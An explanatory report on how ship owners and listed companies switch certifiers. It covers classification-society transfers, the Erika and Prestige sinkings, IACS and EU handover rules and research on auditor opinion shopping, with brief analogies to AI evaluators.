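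Owners are most tempted to change society when an old ship is due for a special survey. Suppose one society would demand 300 tonnes of new steel and another would accept 100. At an invented price of $6,000 a tonne, switching to the second saves the owner $1.2 million. If the smaller job also gets the ship back to work 20 days sooner, at $10,000 a day, the owner gains another $200,000. An owner who plans to scrap the ship in two years has little use for steel that would last ten. The more lenient society needn't be corrupt, because its surveyor may honestly judge the same rust to be less serious.

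Port state control, under which a country inspects foreign ships in its ports and can detain dangerous ones, gives owners another motive to change society. Inspectors can't examine every ship thoroughly, so they use a risk score to choose which ones to inspect. In the late 1990s the European authorities' score, called the target factor, reflected a ship's age, flag, society and past detentions. An owner could hope to attract fewer inspections by joining a society with a better record. Owners can easily find such societies because port authorities publish inspection results, as the German flag administration explains in Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking*.

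An owner who wants to save on steel looks for a lenient society, while one who wants to avoid port inspectors looks for a respected one. The owner of a rusty ship would do best with a respected society whose local surveyor is lenient.

### The Erika's four societies

The oil tanker Erika became the best-known example of class-hopping after it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999. Soon afterwards, Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* reported complaints that owners could change classification society too easily. The fullest account is the *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* by CPEM, France's permanent commission of enquiry into accidents at sea.

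A Japanese yard built the ship in 1975. Over 24 years it had eight names, four managers and four classification societies: Japan's Nippon Kaiji Kyokai until 1980, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) until 1993, France's Bureau Veritas until 1998 and Italy's RINA until the end. All four belonged to IACS, so the owners always used reputable societies.

CPEM traces the ship's structural trouble to 1990, when its owners began converting some cargo tanks to carry seawater as ballast. The steel in those tanks had little or no protective coating. Seawater and salty air corroded it, and heated oil in neighbouring tanks caused condensation that made the corrosion worse. The No. 2 pair of tanks, just forward of the middle of the ship, were the worst affected.

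Inspectors looked at the ship many times in its last three years. The main findings were these:

| Date | Inspector | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Bureau Veritas | No. 2 tanks in unacceptable condition, with up to 19% of steel thickness gone | Order to replace the worst parts |
| December 1997 | Port inspectors, Rotterdam | Several defects, including a corroded bulkhead in the crew's quarters | 24-hour detention |
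| February 1998 | RINA, before accepting the ship | Deck plating 18% to 68% thinner, holes, cracked frames in the No. 2 tanks | Unacceptable without major repairs |
| May 1998 | Port inspectors, Stavanger | 11 defects, including hull corrosion | No detention |
| June to August 1998 | RINA, special survey | Parts of the No. 2 tanks up to 27% thinner | Repairs, then RINA's highest class |
| May 1999 | Port inspectors, Sardinia | No defects, after a check of certificates only | Lower priority for inspection |
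| November 1999 | RINA, annual survey | Thinning deck beams and a corroded ladder in the No. 2 tanks | Order for new measurements by January 2000 |

The Erika moved to RINA in the middle of this sequence. The ship's managers, the Italian company Panship, first planned the change for March 1998. RINA's surveyor spent two days aboard in Turkey that February and reported severe deterioration, so Panship postponed the change. The Erika kept trading with its Bureau Veritas certificate. In June that certificate was expiring and a special survey was due. Bureau Veritas granted a few days' extension so that the ship could reach a repair yard in Montenegro, where it moved to RINA's class.

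The yard replaced about 100 tonnes of steel, including 8% to 9% of the deck. CPEM criticised the work on several points. In some places the yard had fitted plates 12 or 14 millimetres thick where the originals were 16. Nobody checked the welds with X-rays or ultrasound. RINA's surveyor was not always there, and RINA's head office received the thickness measurements for analysis in September, when the ship was already back in service.

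RINA did the next annual survey in two parts. In August 1999 its surveyor looked at the engine and the system that keeps the cargo tanks from exploding. RINA did not survey the hull until 22 November, a week after the period CPEM gives for the survey had ended. The surveyor saw enough corrosion in the No. 2 tanks to ask for new thickness measurements, but did not take any. RINA let the ship sail on the condition that the owner have the measurements taken by the end of January.

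On 11 December, during a storm in the Bay of Biscay, the wall between a full cargo tank and the No. 2 starboard ballast tank gave way. The side of the ship tore off early the next morning, and about two hours later the hull broke in two. Rescuers saved all 26 crew. The Malta Independent's *Maltese Official among 19 charged with 'Erika' disaster* (2004) reports that 15,000 tonnes of oil polluted 400 kilometres of coast.

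Other inspectors could have caught what the societies missed, but none of them got a proper look at the tanks. Port inspectors usually visit while a tanker is loading or unloading, when entering the tanks is very difficult. Oil companies inspected the Erika seven times in its last year and had the same problem, so they read documents and asked the captain instead. Norway had asked for the ship to get priority for inspection after finding hull corrosion in Stavanger, when its target factor would have been 40. Inspectors in Sardinia then looked only at certificates and cancelled the priority, and by the time the ship sank its target factor was just 12. A second inspection that relies on the original certifier's paperwork can do little to expose a wrongful pass.

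### How far the transfer explains the loss

The Erika changed classification society just as a costly survey fell due, and the repairs done under the new society were poor. CPEM calls those repairs a decisive factor in the events leading to the accident. MarineLink's *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion* (2000) reports the French investigators' view that the ship would have held together if it had been as seaworthy as the societies claimed.

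RINA's later conduct also suggests it had been too lenient with some of its clients. In the first three months of 2000 it withdrew class from 22 ships, including six oil tankers more than 25 years old, after internal checks prompted by the accident, according to MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000). RINA said their owners could not or would not meet its standards. If so, some of those ships should probably have lost their class earlier.

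Other facts count against the idea that Panship found a lenient society. RINA's first report on the ship was scathing. In August 1999 RINA also found serious failings in Panship's own safety management and recommended that Malta, the Erika's flag state, suspend the company's safety certificate, but Malta did nothing. A society that cared only about keeping Panship as a client would be unlikely to recommend that.

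CPEM reports that the owner changed society on Panship's advice. Panship may have had an innocent reason for this advice. It had gone to RINA for its own safety audit as soon as it was formed, and a manager that already deals with one society can save time and money by using it for its ships too.

CPEM doesn't show that Bureau Veritas would have demanded more steel or better welding for the same ship in the same yard. The list of repairs was based on Bureau Veritas's recommendations and RINA's February survey. The corrosion was well advanced before RINA took over the ship's classification, and both earlier societies, ABS and Bureau Veritas, had classed the ship while its ballast tanks were deteriorating.

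The transfer itself probably did harm in one way, because it left no time to prepare for the special survey. According to CPEM, an owner and a society should start preparing almost a year ahead, but RINA took over the ship, which was in very bad condition, a few days after it reached the yard. A society that had known the ship for five years might have planned the work better, though Bureau Veritas had known about the tanks for over a year without getting them fixed.

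The causes of the sinking were corrosion, bad repairs and weak surveys. RINA disputed parts of this explanation. According to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*, RINA's preliminary investigation found that the loss began with a crack low in the hull, which people misjudged and mishandled for 18 hours. CPEM faulted the captain for not following his emergency plan, but concluded that by then nothing could have saved the ship. In both accounts, the transfer was at most a contributing cause.

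The case nevertheless shows the risk of relying on disclosure. RINA's own surveyor had seen cracks and holes in the Erika four months earlier, so RINA already had the most important information, and its certification can't be blamed on hidden defects. Requiring an old certifier to pass on its findings helps only if the new one acts on them properly.

### What the courts made societies pay

France prosecuted RINA along with the people and companies that ran and chartered the ship. ITIC's *ERIKA*, a case summary from an insurer of shipping businesses, reports that court-appointed experts said serious corrosion in the No. 2 tanks had made the sinking inevitable. In January 2008 a Paris criminal court convicted RINA, the oil company Total, the owner's representative and the head of Panship of causing pollution.

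The court convicted RINA of carelessly renewing the ship's certificate after an inspection that fell below professional standards, not of accepting a ship from another society. It fined RINA €375,000 and ordered the four defendants to pay about €192 million in damages between them. RINA argued unsuccessfully that it shared Malta's state immunity because it issued safety certificates on Malta's behalf. France's highest court upheld the convictions in September 2012.

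In the earlier model of a certifier's choice, a judgment like this raises *C*, the cost of exposure. But the final ruling came almost 13 years after the sinking, and a manager deciding today whether to offend a client may not expect to still be there when the penalty comes. Also, no court would have examined RINA's survey if the owner had scrapped the Erika in November 1999, before it sank.

Courts elsewhere have been more lenient toward societies. Okere (2007), in *The Contemporary Perception of Classification Societies from a Legal Perspective*, explains that cargo owners sue societies because their contracts with ship owners limit what they can recover. A leading English case concerned the Nicholas H, a cargo ship whose hull cracked in 1986. A surveyor from the society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai first recommended permanent repairs, but agreed to temporary ones after the ship's owners objected.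 The ship sank within days. In 1995 the House of Lords ruled that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

The Nicholas H also shows that an owner can get an easier verdict without changing society. The surveyor knew what the ship needed but gave way when the client complained. The judges worried that holding societies liable would make them more defensive and add another layer of insurance to the cost of shipping. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that AI auditors facing heavy damages would refuse the riskiest work.

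The clearest contrast with the Erika is the tanker Prestige, which had been in ABS's class since it was built in 1976. Its hull failed in November 2002 and it sank off northwest Spain, according to the Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Report of the investigation into the loss of the Bahamian registered tanker*. Like the Erika, it carried heavy fuel oil in a single hull, and at 26 it was slightly older than the Erika had been. ABS had completed a special survey in China in 2001 and an annual survey in Dubai six months before the loss.

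Spain sued ABS in New York for the cost of the pollution, accusing it of recklessness in classing the ship. In 2010 a federal judge ruled that a classification society had no duty to a coastal country to avoid recklessness. An appeals court upheld the result in 2012 on the narrower ground that Spain had not produced enough evidence of recklessness, and ABS paid Spain nothing. The appeals ruling came within weeks of the French decision against RINA.

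Two ships are too few to show whether owners often change classification society, or whether doing so makes an accident more likely. They do show that an old tanker could pass its surveys and then break up, whether its owners had changed its society three times or never. Staying with one society also carries a risk, because surveyors may get used to a ship's defects or to its owner.

### What inspection data show about owners who move

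The best-known study, Cariou and Wolff's *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (2011), used six years of port inspection data on 7,500 ships to test their suspicion that owners change flag or society to avoid future inspections.

Their method, a bivariate probit model, estimates the chances of two yes-or-no events together. In its general form it gives each ship two hidden scores:

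*F* = *a* × *X* + *u*

*S* = *b* × *X* + *v*

*X* stands for the ship's known characteristics, such as its age and condition, and *a* and *b* are estimated weights. The ship changes flag if *F* is above zero and changes society if *S* is above zero. *u* and *v* cover everything the researchers cannot observe. The model allows them to be correlated because a single event, such as the sale of a ship, can lead to a new flag and a new society at once.

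Cariou and Wolff found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and society. Ships that had changed before were also more likely to change again. We would expect both results if some owners were shopping for easier treatment.

A change of society does not prove that the owner wanted a more lenient one. Old and neglected ships often change hands, and a new owner may bring in its usual society without thinking about inspections. A ship that changes society repeatedly may have an owner who is looking for leniency, or it may have had many owners. The data also come from ships that port inspectors chose to examine, and inspectors look for risky ships, so the pattern across the world fleet could be weaker or stronger. Even perfectly predicting which ships change society would not show whether the new society was more lenient than the old one.

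Most transfers can be harmless even if bad ships change society at a higher rate. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 ships are in bad condition, and 10% of the bad ships and 5% of the others change society in a year. The bad ships are twice as likely to move, but they account for only 10 of the 55 transfers. The other 45 involve sound ships, whose owners may want lower fees, faster service or one society for a whole fleet.

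That example is not an estimate of the true share. *Classification Societies and Maritime Safety*, by Fulconis and Lissillour, describes the academic literature on how societies behave strategically as very limited. The Erika's history suggests that ordinary causes matter. The ship moved to ABS in 1980, the same year it got a new owner and a new manager, and to RINA in the same year that Panship took over. A change of management explains the timing of a transfer at least as well as a search for leniency does, and sometimes both explanations will be true.

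Other studies examine whether the choice of society is connected with safety at all. *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2009) analysed 26,515 inspections in the Indian Ocean region. The ship's age contributed most to detention (40%), followed by the recognised organisation (31%) and the place of inspection (17%). The recognised organisation is usually the ship's classification society acting for its flag state. *On ship Detentions* (2023), which used monthly data from European and Asian port authorities for 2010 to 2021, also found class and flag to be among the main factors.

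These results make it plausible that some societies certify worse ships than others. A lax society might let good ships decay. Owners of bad ships might also shop for a lax society, which would then have a poor record from the day they joined. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same ships before and after a transfer and compare them with similar ships that stayed with their society.

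*On ship Detentions* found that detentions rose with freight rates. The researchers had expected owners to take more care when rates were high, because a detained ship would lose more income. One possible reason is that a day in the repair yard also costs more when rates are high, so owners put off the work. CPEM found that the Erika, by contrast, earned too little to cover its costs without drastic cuts in maintenance. Owners may therefore be tempted to avoid repairs whether earnings are high or low.

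Ship owners can change flag quickly when they have a strong reason. Lloyd's List's *Flag hopping an increasingly popular deceptive shipping tactic among sanctioned fleet* reports that 36% of the ships that came under sanctions in 2025 had already changed flag. Those owners were trying to escape sanctions rather than the cost of steel repairs, and a new flag does not require a new hull survey, as a new classification society might. But the figure suggests that a penalty attached to a ship's current registration can drive owners to look for another.

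A change of classification society is most useful to a regulator as a warning sign when it coincides with other risk factors. A sound ship that changes society after a sale needs little extra attention, but a 23-year-old tanker with corroded tanks that changes just before its special survey needs a great deal, preferably from an inspector who can enter the tanks.

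## What a ship's old society must tell the new one

When a ship owner changes classification society, the old society must hand over its records to the new one, provided both work under the common rules of IACS, the association whose members class most of the world's tonnage. IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), known as PR1A, sets this requirement and also forbids the new society to certify the ship for trade while surveys or repairs are overdue. IACS has revised the procedure three times since, according to its *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025). The revisions concern certain tank inspections, the plans of passenger ships and the wording of one term, and do not change the handover requirement.

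### From the owner's request to the new certificate

The owner must first write to the new society and give it permission to obtain the ship's status from the old one, so an owner can't transfer a ship and keep its record private. The new society then has two working days to notify the old society, and the old society has two working days to reply with a list of every overdue survey and every open condition of class, with due dates. For tankers and bulk carriers, the old society also sends its latest report on the state of the hull and any plan it has for the next major survey. If the old society knows that a surveyor has been aboard but hasn't yet received the report, it must warn the new society that more conditions may follow.

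Within five working days, the old society sends its corrosion limits, which set how much steel each part of the ship may lose before the owner has to replace it. Within a month, it makes its survey records available, including the thickness measurements from the last special survey and any taken since. It also passes on records it received in earlier transfers that took place after 1 July 2001. The new society can ask earlier societies for their records too, which would be worth doing for a ship that had changed society as often as the Erika.

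The new society must also survey the ship, even if the records show nothing is due. The minimum survey depends on the ship's age, with some exceptions for gas carriers and other special types.

| Age of ship | Minimum hull survey by the new society |
|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Annual survey |
| 5 to 10 years | Annual survey, plus a sample of ballast tanks |
| 10 to 20 years | Annual survey, plus a sample of ballast tanks and cargo spaces |
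| 15 to 20 years, tankers and bulk carriers | As thorough as a special survey or the mid-cycle survey, whichever is due next |
| 20 years and over | As thorough as a special survey |

The ship's age also determines who checks overdue work. If the ship is under 15, the new society may do it, but must hold the owner to what the old society specified. Once the ship is 15, only the old society can. The owner of an older ship who has quarrelled with the old society about a rusting deck therefore can't have a more lenient surveyor approve the repair. The old society is losing the client, so unless the owner has other ships with it, it has no future fees to protect by being lenient, and *V* in the earlier model of the certifier's choice is almost zero. However, the old society might be too harsh out of spite, and an owner in a hurry to get a ship back to work could do little about it.

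Conditions that are not yet due transfer with the ship. The new society lists them with their original due dates, and its certificate is valid only if the owner meets those dates. The new society cannot issue any certificate until the ship's flag state has had three working days to give its own instructions.

### A 17-year-old tanker with two open conditions

Suppose the owner of a 17-year-old oil tanker asks to change society on Monday 2 March 2026. The old society has imposed two conditions of class. One was to replace corroded plating in a ballast tank by 31 January, which the owner hasn't done. The other is to repair a leaking cargo valve by 31 May. The latest dates that PR1A allows, along with invented dates for the repair and the certificate, would be these:

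| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The owner sends the request and the permission to release records |
| 4 March | Deadline for the new society to notify the old one |
| 6 March | Deadline for the old society to report both conditions |
| 11 March | Deadline for the old society to send its corrosion limits |
| 27 March | The old society's surveyor accepts the new plating, and the new society finishes its own survey |
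| 30 March | The new society issues an interim certificate that lists the valve, and the tanker sails |
| 4 April | Deadline for the old society to make its full survey records available |
| 30 April | Deadline for the new society to report that it has issued the certificate |
| 31 May | Deadline for the owner to repair the valve |

The tanker resumes trading five days before the old society must produce the full file. PR1A requires the new society to review that file before it finally accepts the ship into class, but the ship can trade on an interim certificate. The new society receives the most urgent information first. If the old society discovers another overdue item within the following month, the owner must deal with it at the next port or lose the interim certificate, unless the ship sails directly to a suitable port for the work without trading on the way.

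The owner could have done better by asking earlier. A condition counts as overdue only if its date has passed when the old society receives the new society's request. If the request had arrived in mid-January, the plating would still have been due on 31 January, to the old society's specification, but the new society's surveyor would have decided whether the repair was good enough.

PR1A also doesn't cover defects that the old society never wrote down. In the earlier example, an owner hoped to save 200 tonnes of steel, worth $1.2 million, by finding an easier society. If an overdue condition from the old society already covers 120 of those tonnes, PR1A removes $720,000 of the saving. The remaining $480,000 is for steel that the old society would have rejected at its next special survey but hasn't yet measured. The new society will measure that steel, and a lenient one may let it pass. A handover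 file for AI evaluators would likewise miss any problem that the old evaluator hadn't recorded.

An owner may also be able to sound out a new society before the old one is notified. For ships over 15 years old, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) offers a free condition survey before the transfer process starts, according to its *Transfer of Class*. The survey helps ABS avoid bad ships, but the owner also learns what ABS is likely to demand. Because the duty to notify the old society begins with a formal request, an owner who dislikes those demands can drop the transfer without the old society being notified. If several societies offered such surveys, an owner could compare their likely demands and apply only to the most lenient.

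ABS evidently wants the business, and its *Transfer of Class FAQs* promises owners "minimal disruption to operations, at a minimal cost". But tankers and some other ships need special approval from ABS's chief surveyor if they are over 20 years old and above 80,000 tonnes deadweight (the weight a ship can carry), so the local office that would win the client can't accept the riskiest ships on its own.

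### When the rule began

Accounts differ on when the Transfer of Class Agreement, as people in shipping still call these rules, took effect. IACS (2022) lists the association's council meetings back to 1969 but has no entry for the agreement. The date of July 2009 on PR1A is misleading, because IACS was reviewing all its procedures that month and reissued this one with a new revision number. PR1A refers to records from transfers after 1 July 2001, which suggests that societies were already exchanging files by then.

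EU law already had transfer rules before 2009. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) replaced parts of a 1994 directive that lawmakers had amended several times. The duty to hand over a ship's history and the ban on new certificates while work is overdue both come from that directive. The regulation's main addition on transfers was a requirement for societies to agree special precautions for certain ships, including all those aged 15 or over.

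### What stands behind the rule

PR1A is an agreement between competitors, and IACS leaves the first stage of enforcing it to them. An old society with clear grounds to think that the new society has broken the rules must raise the matter with the new society, and IACS has a complaints procedure if they can't settle it. The old society has just lost a client to the new one, so it has a motive to look closely. But it may be the new society in a later transfer and prefer not to start a quarrel.

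The EU regulation also gives a public authority, the European Commission, the power to punish societies. It applies to societies that the EU recognises to work for its member governments, and one of its stated aims is to stop ships "changing class to avoid carrying out necessary repairs". The Commission must assess each recognised society at least every two years, and no contract can block its access to the information it needs. It can fine a society up to 5% of its average annual turnover from the work covered, or withdraw recognition in the worst cases. A society with €200 million of such turnover could be fined up to €10 million, far more than the €375,000 that a French court fined RINA over the Erika. A society must also not depend substantially on one company for its revenue, which limits how much any single owner can threaten it.

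The regulation also makes transfers visible to port inspectors and the public. A recognised society has to report every transfer, suspension or withdrawal of class to the database that European port inspectors use, together with any overdue surveys and all conditions, overdue or not. It must do this as soon as it records the information in its own systems, and no later than 72 hours after the event. It must also publish the information on its website, except for conditions that are not yet overdue. In the tanker example, port inspectors would learn about both the plating and the valve, but the public would learn only about the plating.

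Port inspection records also put pressure on societies. Port authorities publish results by society, and the regulation told the Commission to draw on such data when it set standards for societies' performance. A society that accepts too many bad ships should see its detentions rise and its better clients become uneasy. This works better for large societies than for small ones, which have too few inspections to tell laxity from chance. Suppose the typical society is to blame for a detention in 2% of inspections and a lax one in 4%. Over 1,000 inspections, the lax society can expect 40 detentions and the typical one 20, a gap too wide to be luck. Over 100 inspections, the lax society can expect only four, and a typical society would have four or more by chance about one time in seven.

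A society can also improve its record by expelling its worst ships. Expulsion is often the right decision, but it doesn't make the ship safer, and the owner will look for a society that cares less about its ranking.

Insurers have the most direct interest, since they pay when a ship or its cargo is lost. The Institute Classification Clause of 2001, a standard term in London's cargo insurance market, generally limits the agreed premium rates to ships classed by an IACS member. For other ships, the cargo owner normally has to tell the insurer, who can set new terms. Under the Institute Time Clauses of 1995, London's standard hull insurance terms, a ship owner's cover ends automatically when the ship changes society, unless the insurer has agreed otherwise in writing. To stay covered, the owner therefore has to tell the insurer about the move, and the insurer can ask the reason for it.

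### How the club could shut out rivals

These arrangements also make IACS membership very valuable. A society outside the association could be as strict as any member, but cargo on its clients' ships might be harder to insure, and a ship that later moved to a member could face a much longer inspection than one coming from another member. Owners therefore had good reason to avoid outside societies, and the existing members decided who could join.

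In January 2008 European Commission officials raided the head offices of five IACS members and the association's secretariat. According to the European Commission's *Commission paves way for more competition in ship classification market* (2009), the Commission suspected IACS of keeping other societies from joining, from taking part in its technical working groups and from seeing the background documents to its technical rules. A society that can't see how the members interpret a rule will struggle to prove that it applies the rule equally well. The Commission did not object to the exchange of ships' records.

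The case ended in October 2009 without a ruling on whether IACS had broken the law. IACS disputed the accusations but offered promises, which the Commission made binding for five years. If IACS broke them, the Commission could fine it up to 10% of its turnover without proving a breach of competition law.

IACS's *Commitments Offered to the European Commission* set out ten membership criteria, including technical staff, experience with new ships, independence from ship owners, and enough surveyors in other countries for the size of the society's fleet. A rejected applicant could appeal to an independent board. Societies outside the association could join its working groups and use its technical rules for free. They could also have accredited outside auditors check them against the association's quality scheme, on the same terms as members. PR1A now applies to societies under that scheme whether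 or not they belong to IACS, so a competent outsider can take part in ordinary transfers.

Outside auditors replaced the association's own staff for these checks, which removed one conflict of interest but introduced another, because under the commitments each society chooses its own auditor. A society that wanted an easy assessment could look for a lenient auditor, just as an owner might look for a lenient society.

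Three societies joined soon afterwards, the Indian Register in June 2010 and the Croatian and Polish registers in mid-2011. This may mean the old criteria had kept out societies that could meet the published ones. But all three had been associates of IACS, and the Indian Register still was one, so they might eventually have become members without the case.

The Polish register's history shows why an association like IACS needs the power to exclude societies. IACS ended the register's associate status in June 2000 after investigating the loss of the Leader L, which sank that March, killing 18 people. If IACS couldn't expel a society, its members would have to accept ships based on surveys they didn't trust. The European Commission accepted this point, and in its summary of the decision, published in Polish as *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 14 października 2009 r* (2010), it reasoned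 that the new criteria kept membership demanding while removing barriers that served no purpose.

### Whether the handover works

There is little evidence on how well the handover rules work. The European Parliament's *Common rules and standards for ship inspection and survey organisations* says the Commission reported in 2015 that practically all the EU provisions were in operation but that it was too early to assess their impact. The Commission's finding covers adoption of the procedures but doesn't measure how many bad transfers or accidents they prevented. Cariou and Wolff found that ships in poor condition changed society more often, but they didn't compare owners' behaviour under weak and strong handover rules.

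A researcher could look for an effect when ships turn 15, the age at which the old society takes over checking overdue repairs. If owners had been switching societies to get those repairs approved more cheaply, transfers of ships with overdue conditions should drop just after that age. But a special survey also falls due at about 15, and tankers and bulk carriers start to face a tougher entry survey, so a drop might reflect all of these changes together.

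IACS's notes on its revisions give some idea of how handovers have gone. Some old societies had sent the report of the last special survey without its thickness measurements, which may be the most useful part of an old ship's file, and argued that the owner should supply them. In 2012 IACS rewrote the rule to say that the old society must provide them. In 2024 it added to the list of plans that a passenger ship's owner must supply, after European officials raised concerns that fire control plans and other essential drawings were not always available following a transfer.

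These examples show that a general duty to hand over records leaves room for disagreement about what the records include. IACS was still finding omissions 15 years after it reissued the procedure. The examples also show why it helps to have one body that hears about failed handovers and can change the rule for everyone. We can't tell from either example how often an owner used a missing document to avoid a repair.

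The rule's most likely benefit is that an owner can't escape an overdue repair by moving to another society in the scheme. There is less reason to expect it to affect owners who leave before the old society finds the defect, or who move to a society that never agreed to the rules.

### Tankers that leave the system

PR1A binds only societies that undergo checks under the IACS quality scheme. It does not require other societies to ask for a ship's records, wait for overdue repairs or carry out an entry survey of any particular depth. An owner who faces an expensive condition of class can therefore escape it by moving the ship to a society outside the scheme, though this usually brings worse insurance and more attention from port inspectors.

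Such departures are at least easy to notice. An EU-recognised society must report a withdrawal of class and any overdue work within 72 hours, the same deadline as for a transfer. The Motorship's *IACS highlights leavers* describes a public list on the IACS website of ships that have lost their class, with the date and reason for each. IACS expected to add around 2,000 ships a year. Many of those ships would have left for ordinary reasons, so the number doesn't measure how many owners were avoiding repairs.

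The consequences of leaving a society deter owners who need Western insurers and European ports, but since 2022 many tanker owners have needed neither. In December of that year, the G7 countries and the EU barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude oil sold above a capped price. Traders who wanted a higher price turned to a separate fleet of tankers, many of them old, with insurers and managers outside the countries that enforce the cap. An owner in that trade loses little if a London cargo clause excludes the ship, because the cargo would not have been insured in London anyway.

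Sanctions can also force a ship out of the scheme. By October 2025 the EU had put 557 ships on a list that bars them from its ports and prohibits European companies from providing them with a wide range of shipping services. A European society may therefore have to drop a tanker whatever its condition, and the owner then has to find a society that the ban doesn't cover. An ageing ship thus passes to a certifier that doesn't have to learn what the last one found. The result is much the same as in certifier shopping, though the owner may have been content with the old society's surveys.

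Not every society outside IACS is lenient. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, IACS withdrew the membership of the Russian Maritime Register, which had belonged since 1969. Losing membership did not make the register's surveyors less competent, but it ended the supervision that came with membership, including regular checks under the IACS scheme and complaints from fellow members.

Lloyd's List's figure for sanctioned ships that changed flag does not show how many also changed society, or how many of those chose a weaker one. But the two decisions are connected because the flag state decides which societies may issue safety certificates on its behalf. An owner who wants to use an obscure society may first need a flag that accepts it.

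A tanker that leaves the scheme can return. Polski Rejestr Statków's *Publication 97/P* (2025), the Polish register's version of the IACS rules, normally requires a plan review and a full special survey, with thickness measurements and a dry-docking, for a ship from outside the scheme. The register can reduce these requirements if a society in the scheme classed the ship within the previous five years and the ship has not been altered since it left. The register must then apply at least the ordinary transfer rules or, if it previously classed the ship itself, complete all overdue surveys and conditions.

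That concession is smaller than it sounds, because a ship that has been away for four years will have many surveys overdue. The missing history is harder to replace, because the outside society has no duty under these rules to hand over its records. The Polish register might have to rely on the owner to say where the tanker ran aground, which cracks were welded and whether anyone had looked inside the ballast tanks since it left.

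## Company auditors: announcing a change and forcing one

A company that sells shares to the public must hire an accounting firm to check its annual accounts, and it normally chooses and pays that firm itself. Researchers know much more about these choices than about ship owners' choice of classification society, because listed companies publish their auditor's name and opinion every year. Regulators have tried two remedies on a large scale. The United States makes companies announce a change of auditor and describe any dispute that came before it. Italy, and later the whole EU, made companies change audit firm after a set number of years.

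### The opinion a company would have received

An auditor can give a company's accounts a clean opinion or a modified one, which warns readers of a problem. The most common serious warning is a going-concern opinion, which means the auditor doubts whether the company can stay in business. Such a warning can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money. Accountants call it "opinion shopping" when managers choose an auditor to avoid a warning.

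Early American studies examined whether companies that changed auditor after a bad opinion moved to a more lenient auditor. Mostly they didn't, and several researchers concluded that shopping didn't work. But these studies ignored companies that kept their auditor, and a company is also shopping if it stays because any other firm would be harsher.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping*, asked a different question about British companies. What opinion would each company have received if it had made the opposite choice about switching? Nobody can observe that opinion, so Lennox estimated it with a model fitted to companies that switched and companies that stayed. In simplified form, the model gives each company a score:

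*S* = *a* × *M* + *b* × *D* + *c* × *D* × *M* + *e* × *X*

*M* is 1 if last year's opinion was modified and 0 if it was clean. *D* is 1 if the company dismissed its auditor and 0 if it didn't. *X* stands for the company's profits, debts, size and other characteristics. A higher score means a higher chance of a modified opinion. The weights *b* and *c* measure how differently new and existing auditors treat similar companies.

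Setting *D* to 0 gives *P0*, the company's estimated chance of a bad opinion if it keeps its auditor, and setting *D* to 1 gives *P1*, its estimated chance with a new one. In a second model, companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when *P0* was higher than *P1*. Lennox concluded that British companies would have received bad opinions more often if they had made the opposite choices.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to American companies between 1996 and 1998, with 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals. The estimates were 0.17 for *b* and −0.85 for *c*, so new auditors were slightly harsher than existing ones on companies with a clean record and much more lenient on companies with a bad opinion the year before. Based on those two weights alone, switching auditors would cut the chance of a second bad opinion from 60%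 to about 33% for a company with a bad opinion the year before, and would raise the chance of a bad opinion from 5% to about 7% for a company with a clean record.

Lennox classed 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%, as opinion shopping. In these cases, switching auditors cut the chance of a bad opinion by 18 percentage points on average, while in the others it raised the chance by almost two points. Earlier studies had combined the two groups, so their results showed little overall improvement.

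The 17% could include dismissals made for other reasons. Lennox classed a dismissal as shopping whenever *P0* was higher than *P1*, so a company that left to save on fees would count if its *P0* happened to be higher. The model also lacks some of the information an auditor has. A company that repaired its finances in the same year that it changed auditor, for example, may have deserved the better opinion.

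Two other results make shopping a more likely explanation. The dismissals that Lennox classed as shopping came on average 49 days before the financial year ended, compared with 105 days for the rest. A company that waits has a better idea of what its auditor will say, and gives the next auditor less time to find the problem. Audit committees, the board members who oversee the audit, also seem to have been suspicious. They approved 38% of the shopping dismissals and 65% of the others. Independent members were more likely to leave a committee that had disapproved, though Lennox couldn't tell whether they resigned or managers pushed them out.

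### More auditors to choose from

Since 2004, auditors of larger American companies have also given an opinion on internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. An auditor that finds a "material weakness", a flaw that could let a major error through, must give an adverse opinion, but a less serious flaw does not require one. Auditors can honestly disagree about how serious a flaw is, so a company can look for one that will judge it more leniently.

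Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) applied Lennox's method to these opinions in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*. Their data covered 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011, all starting with a Big Four accounting firm as auditor. They found that companies would have received adverse opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice about whether to keep or dismiss their auditor.

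They then compared local audit markets, measuring competition partly by the gap in market share between a company's auditor and that auditor's nearest rival in the same city. A small gap means the company has a close substitute. On their main measure of shopping, companies shopped successfully where competition was high, but there was no significant sign of this where competition was low. A second measure showed some shopping in less competitive markets too.

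Newton and colleagues also found opinion shopping in competitive markets among companies that stood to gain by keeping their auditor. Publicising the study, the American Accounting Association explained that opinion shopping can lead a company to decide against switching. An unspoken threat to leave may be enough to get a favourable opinion.

Late dismissals were again the most suspicious. All nine versions of the main test found shopping among the 85 companies that dismissed their auditor in the second half of the year, and none found it among the 237 that did so earlier. In the late group, 54% moved to a firm outside the Big Four, compared with a third of the early group. The evidence was weaker for companies that moved from one Big Four firm to another, which suggests that the smaller firms were often the lenient ones. But 85 dismissals over seven years is a small sample to base a rule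 on.

The number of material weaknesses that companies reported fell from 629 in the first year of the requirement to 141 in 2011, a drop that worried regulators. Shopping can't account for it, because Newton and colleagues found about as much shopping in the later years as in the earlier ones.

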